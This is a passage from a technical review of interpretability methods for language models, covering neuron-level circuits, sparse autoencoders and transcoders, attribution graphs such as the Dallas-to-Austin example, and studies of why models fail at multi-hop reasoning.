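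$$f_i = \max(0,\; x\cdot e_i + c_i)$$

Researchers can follow a signal through the layer by checking which features respond to it and what those features add to the layer's output. Lindsey and colleagues build their attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features contribute to the outputs of several later layers.

Attention needs a different design because it mixes information across token positions. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) used three kinds of transcoder to replace all of GPT-2's components with features: one for where each head attends, one for what it copies, and one for the MLPs. The transcoders for where heads attend needed roughly 10 to 20 active features per token, and closer to 20 in the later layers.

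Learned features require a second network, an autoencoder, which takes a lot of compute to train. The autoencoders that researchers often use for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the residual stream (4,096). Each autoencoder has about 268 million weights in its encoder and decoder. A set covering all 32 layers has about 8.6 billion, more than the language model itself. A new or further-trained model may need a new set.

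The reconstruction also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting a single state-of-the-art autoencoder into a model's residual stream usually makes the model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of its compute. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers at once. Published scores made the damage look smaller because they reported prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reducing loss takes more compute when it is already low. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right scaling curve for converting loss to compute is usually hard to find, so the estimate is rough. It also describes the autoencoders of 2024.

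Learned features reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Researchers can correct for this by adding the reconstruction error back as an extra term. The circuit then matches the model, but some of its effect passes through a term that nobody can interpret.

Learned features can be ambiguous too. A larger autoencoder may split one concept into several narrower features. It may also learn a general feature that fails to fire in some cases because a more specific feature fires instead. For example, a "US city" feature might not fire on "Dallas" because a "Dallas" feature does, and a researcher tracing a wrong answer could mistakenly conclude that the model had not represented Dallas as a city.

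### The case for returning to neurons

Researchers accepted these costs because they believed circuits of neurons would be far too large to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested that belief in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers", it should prefer "like" to "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked the units using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number. They then kept the top-ranked units, set the rest to their average activations, and measured on 40 new pairs how much of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verbs remained. They also tested removing only the top-ranked units, which should destroy the preference.

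Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Around 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons, and the figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if it appears at two token positions.

The earlier pessimism arose partly because previous studies made a poor comparison, using the coordinates of the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that sum, the $a_k$ in the formula for the MLP, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest that this works because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with neurons than with the coordinates of the output.

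They also changed the ranking method. Like attribution patching, their method (RelP) multiplies the change in a unit's activation by a gradient, but it takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the model in which the attention weights, the normalisation and part of each neuron's nonlinear function stay fixed at their values for that prompt. Where two varying quantities multiply each other, it halves the gradient so that the scores add up correctly from layer to layer. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients they compared it with took ten. Since they tested every circuit on the original model, the simplification can't have inflated the result. The main weakness is the task, agreement in template sentences, which is among the simplest behaviours to study. A circuit for it shows little about how neurons work together in longer reasoning.

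Tigges and colleagues studied the neurons of a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. On every token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. Setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the prediction loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

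They then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in three ways. A second model that saw only a neuron's description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It also simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, and putting the simulated values into the original model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Finally, texts written from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The simulation is the most informative test because it measures whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. The 95% figure comes from comparing the neuron's passages with random text, and even a vague description such as "place names" might be enough to tell them apart.

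Cammarata, a co-author of that study, goes further and claims that the original evidence for superposition was misread. For instance, the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to Newsroom America's October 2026 report on the essay. *Zoom In* had shown a car feature spreading into several dog neurons, apparently to save space. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron uses that combination of neurons, and that the network was therefore not storing the car feature there.

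He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99% to 100%. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars instead of many for particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated concepts in one neuron. This bears on superposition, which predicts that a shortage of neurons should force unrelated features to share neurons.

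His evidence for language models is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and about 7% have two related ones. Most of the remaining oddities come from what he calls recursive generalization. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" as well, and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the meanings were unrelated.

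What a neuron adds to the residual stream matters as much as what makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of those inputs doesn't mention that token. They read neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates an internal vector into words, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which answers another old objection, that each layer might represent concepts differently.

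They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a researcher can still interpret how the model recalls the fact, but can rarely correct it by changing a single neuron.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, offers a way to reconcile all this with the theory. She expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Her reasons are that the stream needs it more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, which is probably not worth removing through error correction. She also cites a method for breaking a model's weights into components, which yielded fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, the problem that learned features are meant to solve exists in the residual stream but mostly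 not inside the MLP.

### Larger models need more neurons

The finding that most neurons can be switched off came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

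| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in that share grew about 20-fold. Part of this increase may come from the test, which is stricter for larger models. They start from a lower loss, so the same percentage allows a smaller absolute rise. But this could hardly account for a 20-fold increase.

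inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The original measurement had left untouched one expert that processes every token. Once that expert counts, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%, or 12% if the researcher ranks all of them together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends them similar tokens to begin with.

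The two neuron counts are consistent because 286,000 neurons are needed to preserve nearly everything the model predicts at a token, from grammar to subject matter, while a circuit of 200 preserves only one contrast between two verbs. Someone diagnosing a wrong answer is usually interested in a contrast. But most wrong answers involve more than a verb ending, and researchers at Transluce, the lab behind the agreement study, say that neuron circuits were not enough to explain complex behaviour.

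Another reason to be cautious about the percentages for neurons with "one job" is that researchers use different criteria for what that means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five, including whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description, and plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron, for example, has a coherent output but incoherent inputs. Cammarata says that his figure changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test it.

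The choice of texts matters as well. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most valuable for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such tests are reasonable for studying wrong answers, because models give many of them on unusual inputs, where a neuron description that fits ordinary web text may not hold.

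Other critics doubt the general optimism. According to Newsroom America, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. There is also older evidence against using neurons as the unit of study. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model from 2012, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. This is weak evidence about modern transformers, since a change of architecture made such a difference for InceptionV1.

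### Training models with few connections

A third approach is to change how the model learns. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small GPT-2-style models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually kept fewer until about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many entries.

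For each of 20 simple coding tasks, researchers searched for the smallest circuit that still reached a set level of performance. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit closes a Python string with the right quotation mark. One of its neurons detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

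Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this average must shrink as a list gets longer, and predicted that the model would start closing long nested lists wrongly. In tests, the complete model made this mistake. Predicting an error from a proposed mechanism is much stronger evidence for the mechanism than using it to explain an error already observed.

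The drawback is that a sparser model predicts text worse than a denser one of the same total size. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both prediction and interpretability, but the researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and as unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Interpreting each circuit by hand also took about a day. To apply the method to existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges translating between the two models' activations. The results are preliminary, and the bridges bring back the problem of imperfect translation.

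### Which unit suits which task

Neurons are the sensible place to start when investigating a single wrong answer from an open model. Studying them adds no reconstruction error and requires no extra training, so it can begin the day a model comes out. Neurons are also convenient for comparing versions of a model, because fine-tuning changes the weights but keeps the same set of neurons. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its original in this way.

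There is still a stronger case for learned features outside the MLP, because the coordinates of the residual stream and of attention outputs have no special status and so provide no natural units to study. Features also make sense when they have already been trained and the task is to search for an unknown difference. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning by selecting the features whose activations changed most. When a fact depends on dozens of neurons, a feature may combine them into one unit that is easier to interpret. The researcher then has to show that the neurons function as one unit in the model, by intervening on the original model and not just on the reconstruction.

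Weight-sparse models are useful for studying how a transformer can carry out a small algorithm and where that algorithm will fail, but we can't yet use them to explain why a commercial chatbot invented a court case.

Fewer researchers now expect to decompose a whole model into readable parts, whether neurons or learned features. Doing so was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to develop learned features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of particular unwanted behaviours. A partial account of the model is enough to find those causes if it includes the units responsible for the error.

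## Tracing one answer from prompt to output

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know which neurons or features were important and how they affected one another. Anthropic published a method for tracing these effects in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described the method and tested it on a small 18-layer research model, while Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output. The graph is a hypothesis that researchers test by changing activations in the original model.

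### Building a stand-in for one prompt

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If $a^{k}$ is the list of feature activations at layer $k$, the transcoder imitates the MLP at layer $\ell$ with

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

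The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for the open model Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for the 9B version.

Putting these imitations in place of all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest tokens, but errors in early layers also compound in later ones. A stand-in that disagrees with the model this often can't explain particular answers, so researchers build a more exact version for each prompt, the local replacement model:

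1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. At each layer and token position, subtract the transcoder's imitation from the real MLP output. Add the difference back as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node.
3. Hold every attention weight, and the scale of every normalisation step, at the value it had in the original run.

By construction, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

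### The influence of one feature on another

Step 3 makes influence easy to measure. The weights $A_{ij}$ in an attention head's output, $W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}x_j$, normally depend on the stream, so doubling a feature's contribution to $x_j$ might also change the weights. With the weights frozen, the head's output is a fixed weighted sum of its inputs, and doubling a contribution doubles its effect. Normalisation becomes multiplication by a constant, and the transcoder's features replace the MLP's nonlinear step. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's activation threshold.

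The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ then has the weight

$$E_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_{\ell\to t}$ maps a vector written at the source's position and layer $\ell$ to its contribution at the target's position and layer. It sums the contributions from every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A vector that stays in the stream arrives unchanged, while one that passes through a head is multiplied by $A_{ij}W_O W_V$.

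Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has $w = 0.5$, so the edge weight is $4 \times 0.5 = 2$. If another feature contributes 1 and an error node contributes −0.5, the "Texas" feature receives 2.5 in total, and it becomes active if that exceeds its threshold. The edges into a feature always add up to its input. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, and the researchers repeat this for each target they want to explain.

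### Pruning and grouping

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the ones that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $\tilde E$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of each node on each other node, along paths of every length, is

$$B = \tilde E + \tilde E^2 + \tilde E^3 + \dots = (I-\tilde E)^{-1} - I$$

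The first term counts direct edges, the second counts two-step paths, and so on. By default, the researchers keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for 98% of what remains. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. Because the calculation ignores signs, two large contributions that cancel each other out both count as influential.

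Pruning nodes removes some of the explanation. On a prompt asking for an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and had a completeness score of 0.70, while a looser setting kept 236 and scored 0.87. The score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from sources still in the graph, rather than from error nodes or pruned nodes.

Finally, researchers group the remaining features by meaning. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features responded to the word "digital" in different forms and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit, called a supernode. They tried to automate this step, but none of their methods produced all the groupings they needed.

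### From Dallas to Austin

The graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has two main paths that meet near the output. On one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. On the other, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which favours naming a capital city. Both paths activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups also raise that logit directly.

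Some edges also run from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features without passing through "Texas" features, which is what we would expect if the model had simply learned to associate the two cities.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They inhibited groups of features by setting each feature to a negative multiple of its normal activation. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring the results, so they could not adjust either to match.

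| Change to the model | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals | The model handles the whole question as one memorised phrase |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes | The "Texas" step depends on the request for a capital |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model gives answers that are not capitals | The state alone determines the answer |
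| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" | The "Texas" features are a by-product that the model doesn't use |

For the last test, the researchers found features that represent California by tracing the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the California features. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so if the model had relied entirely on the link between Dallas and Austin, this change should not have made it answer "Sacramento".

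The swap is the most informative of the four tests because it predicts a particular new answer. Inhibiting a group of features can disrupt an answer in many ways, most of which would appear to support the graph. Swaps to places that are not US states also changed the answer, though some needed stronger activations, perhaps because those features are less suited to a mechanism for states.

The swap shows that the model can use a state to find its capital, and that this route can override the shortcut when the researchers intervene strongly enough. But none of this measures how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer.

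A graph could also help distinguish the possible causes of a wrong answer such as "Houston". An inactive "Texas" group would suggest that the model failed to identify the state, while large direct edges from "Dallas" to "Houston" would suggest a competing association.

*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) examined which parts of such circuits carry over when the place changes, using prompts that included the Dallas and Oakland pair. Features in early layers transferred in 64% of cases. The features that promote a particular answer were more specialised and lay deeper, at layer 16.4 on average, compared with 6.3 for the early features. This is consistent with the model reusing a general procedure and changing only the final word.

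### How much the interventions prove

Some of the results in the table were nearly certain in advance. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so researchers compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers beforehand and hold them fixed. They also freeze the attention patterns from the original run. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such an experiment will almost always confirm a direct edge, because the graph and the experiment use the same vectors and frozen attention.

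Suppose that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. Inhibiting A lowers B almost automatically, so the real test is whether C and the word's probability also fall. The weakening of "Texas" after the researchers inhibited "Dallas" is therefore weak evidence, and the switch to other state capitals is much stronger. Lindsey and colleagues also give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

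The intervention experiments can show that a group of features is able to change the answer, but they exaggerate how much it normally does. Setting features to zero often changed the answer too little, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so the rest keeps working when they are removed. The researchers also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

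More systematic tests on the 18-layer model gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influenced another agreed fairly well with the effect of removing the first feature (a rank correlation of 0.72). The researchers also made identical changes to the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the two models diverged further with each layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short links than for long chains, which is a drawback for studying reasoning that takes several steps.

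### When the graphs fail to explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. The examples are enough to show that certain mechanisms exist, but the success rate is low for debugging, because someone investigating a wrong answer can't switch to an easier prompt. When the method works, a trained reader can often spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two, although testing it takes longer.

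Many of the failures come from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, and it correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to features active on the tokens after "(B)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer through attention patterns, which the method takes as given. The researchers investigated separately and found three features that seem to mark the correct option, then showed that these features played a crucial part in the answer. If the model had wrongly chosen option A, 1776, a graph might only have traced the answer back to that option without explaining the error.

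Error nodes cause a different problem: they influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitalization. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training.

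A graph also contains only active features, so it can't show that an answer depended on a feature staying inactive. For example, a model may invent a fact when the features that would make it decline to answer are suppressed. Researchers can look for such features by comparing two similar prompts and including any feature active on either one, but they need to know which prompts to compare.

Researchers also choose which features to group together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. Every feature they found was active on only some of the prompts. A label such as "say Austin" therefore describes a set of features that a researcher put together, and someone else might have grouped them differently.

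### Transcoders that skip a step

The Dallas graph can show a Texas step only if the transcoder has learned to represent it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that a transcoder can reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly while leaving out a step. It can rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits.

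The researchers showed this in a two-layer network whose weights they had set by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The network takes four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

$$e=\max(0,a-b-1),\quad f=\max(0,b-a-1),\quad g=\max(0,c-d-1),\quad h=\max(0,d-c-1)$$

and the second layer combines the results:

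$$i=\max(0,\;e+f+g+h-1)$$

If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −1, then $e$ is 1 and $f$ is 0. Each pair that differs contributes 1, so $i$ is 1 when both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The second layer requires the first layer's results, and the network fails if the researchers cut the connection between them.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. When training favoured few active features strongly enough, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four of these each activated for a different input combination whose answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder would show the answer following from the inputs in one step. Per-layer transcoders, which can write only to their own layer, kept the second step.

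The training objective encourages this, because its penalty on an active feature grows with

$$a_s\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\ell \lVert d_s^{\,\ell}\rVert^2}$$

If a feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the expression equals 2. For four separate features that each write to one layer, the values total 4. An early feature can therefore write the results of later steps with a smaller penalty than activating new features at those steps.

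The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it was spread across the model.

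The two kinds of transcoder can also give conflicting explanations. Gemma 2 2B completes a passage of the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph included a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb feature changed "sell" to "selling", and it had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to this feature and suggested that the model had memorised the passage. Memorisation doesn't easily explain the effect on the invented licence, but the cross-layer account could still be right because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma.

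If the transcoder's outputs are correct, a skipped step may not matter for familiar inputs. On unfamiliar ones, a lookup table and a two-step calculation can give different answers, and a researcher who relied on the one-step graph would look for an error in the wrong place.

Because the bias is towards leaving steps out, an intermediate step in a graph deserves more trust than a shortcut. The swap experiment also supports the Texas step. The direct link from Dallas to Austin is less certain, because it could partly reflect the transcoder skipping over Texas. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a milder case of this skipping on a prompt that matched Copenhagen to Denmark. Per-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer version did not show this.

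The simplest remedy the researchers propose is to penalise the vector a feature writes to each layer separately, so that writing to four layers incurs four times the penalty of writing to one. However, a researcher who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. The researchers also suggest letting each feature write only to the next few layers, perhaps five. This would prevent the longest jumps and require less compute for training, though a feature could still skip a step within its range. A third proposal is to reward features during training for tracking the activity of real neurons. Until one of these remedies works, researchers can trace the same prompt with both kinds of transcoder and investigate any step that appears in only one graph.

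### Replications and open tools

Other groups have repeated the method on open models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind jointly reviewed this work, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The replications produced mostly sensible graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. On small models, though, the behaviours tended to be simpler, and there were often too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

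The review compares an attribution graph to a record of one run of a program. The graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how the model stores state capitals in general. Transcoders can also break up geometric structure. For example, other researchers found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, while attribution graphs of addition show something closer to a lookup table.

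In the review's tests on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though not dramatically. The main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the graph traces from the prompt through features rather than from error nodes. A transcoder that skips steps can still score well, because it may leave very little error. Imitating the model's output more closely did not guarantee a better graph either. Further training brought one replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's but lowered its replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

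Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* provides the most direct check on a known mechanism. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a year later than 11. Earlier research had found neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and used it to trace this prompt.

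Many of the most influential features promoted larger numbers, but they matched the known neurons only roughly. One of the strongest favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137, favoured small numbers, which seems wrong for the task. An unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active in phrases such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, and combining many prompts might have filtered out some of these oddities. Even so, anyone who saw only this graph would have struggled to recover the simple rule that the earlier study found.

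The open library *circuit-tracer* lets researchers try this without access to a company's proprietary models. It computes a graph, displays it in a browser and lets users test the graph by changing features. It supports models such as Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters, Qwen 3 up to 14 billion and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, and the tutorial on Gemma 2 2B runs on free cloud hardware. The website Neuronpedia offers the same tool without installation, and its users had made more than 7,000 graphs by the time of the 2025 review. Most available transcoders are per-layer, but *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer ones at larger scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma 3 that also processes images, though it still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

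### Explaining where attention goes

Later work has tried to fill the gap left by frozen attention. Before a head turns its scores into weights, its score for position $j$ when looking from position $i$ is proportional to $x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two more matrices fixed in training. If features with activations $a_s$ and directions $d_s$ make up the stream at each position, and the normalisation scale stays fixed, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

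$$\text{score}_{ij} \;\propto\; \sum_{s\,\in\,i}\ \sum_{t\,\in\,j} a_s a_t\;\, d_s^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\, d_t$$

A large term means that a feature at the current position and another at the earlier position together increased the head's attention to the earlier position. On the World War II question, the pair might be a feature for needing an answer and a feature for a correct option. This analysis is difficult because there are so many pairs. With 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 pairs for every two positions. Several heads may also produce the result together, in which case no single head's pairs would explain it.

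In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain attention patterns through interactions between features and add this information to attribution graphs. The open-model replications had not yet reproduced their method when the 2025 review came out.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of things to interpret by looking for a few understandable directions in the space where a head compares two positions. They find that attention scores are high when features at both positions line up along those directions. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that its attention becomes sparse enough to interpret.

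## Tracing how a model reasons

A model combined two facts correctly for the Dallas prompt, but models can fail to do this even when they can recall each fact separately. For example, a model may correctly complete "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", but get "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" wrong. The fault lies in how the model joins the two steps, so training it on more facts about Yoko Ono would not obviously help.

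### Why models fail to combine facts they know

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) wrote 82,020 questions of this kind using facts from Wikidata. They tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families, with 6.9 billion to 70 billion parameters. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model could still answer after part of it was removed, leaving, for example, "The spouse of Imagine is". For each model, they compared questions it got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

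To find the layer at which the model works out the bridge entity, here John Lennon, the researchers copied the residual stream from one token of the question into a second prompt. That prompt lists names with short descriptions, such as "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", and the model continued the list with a description of its own. If it described John Lennon, the copied activation contained some representation of him.

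When a model answered correctly, the bridge entity usually appeared in the early layers, at the end of "the performer of Imagine". Information then moved to the last token in the middle layers, and the final answer appeared there later. When a model answered wrongly, these events often seemed to happen in the wrong order. In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the averages were:

| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
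|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity first appears | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 |
| Important information first moves to the last token | layer 10.2 | layer 7.5 |

In the failures, the model seems to have passed information on before identifying the performer. Because each layer has its own weights, the layers that can retrieve John Lennon's spouse may already have run by the time "John Lennon" arrives.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues used back-patching to let the model use those layers again. They recorded the residual stream at a later layer, inserted it at the same token in an earlier layer, and reran the model from there. The table shows how often this produced the right answer when they patched the last token.

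| Model | Layers | Bridge appears, right answers | Bridge appears, wrong answers | Wrong answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 62% |

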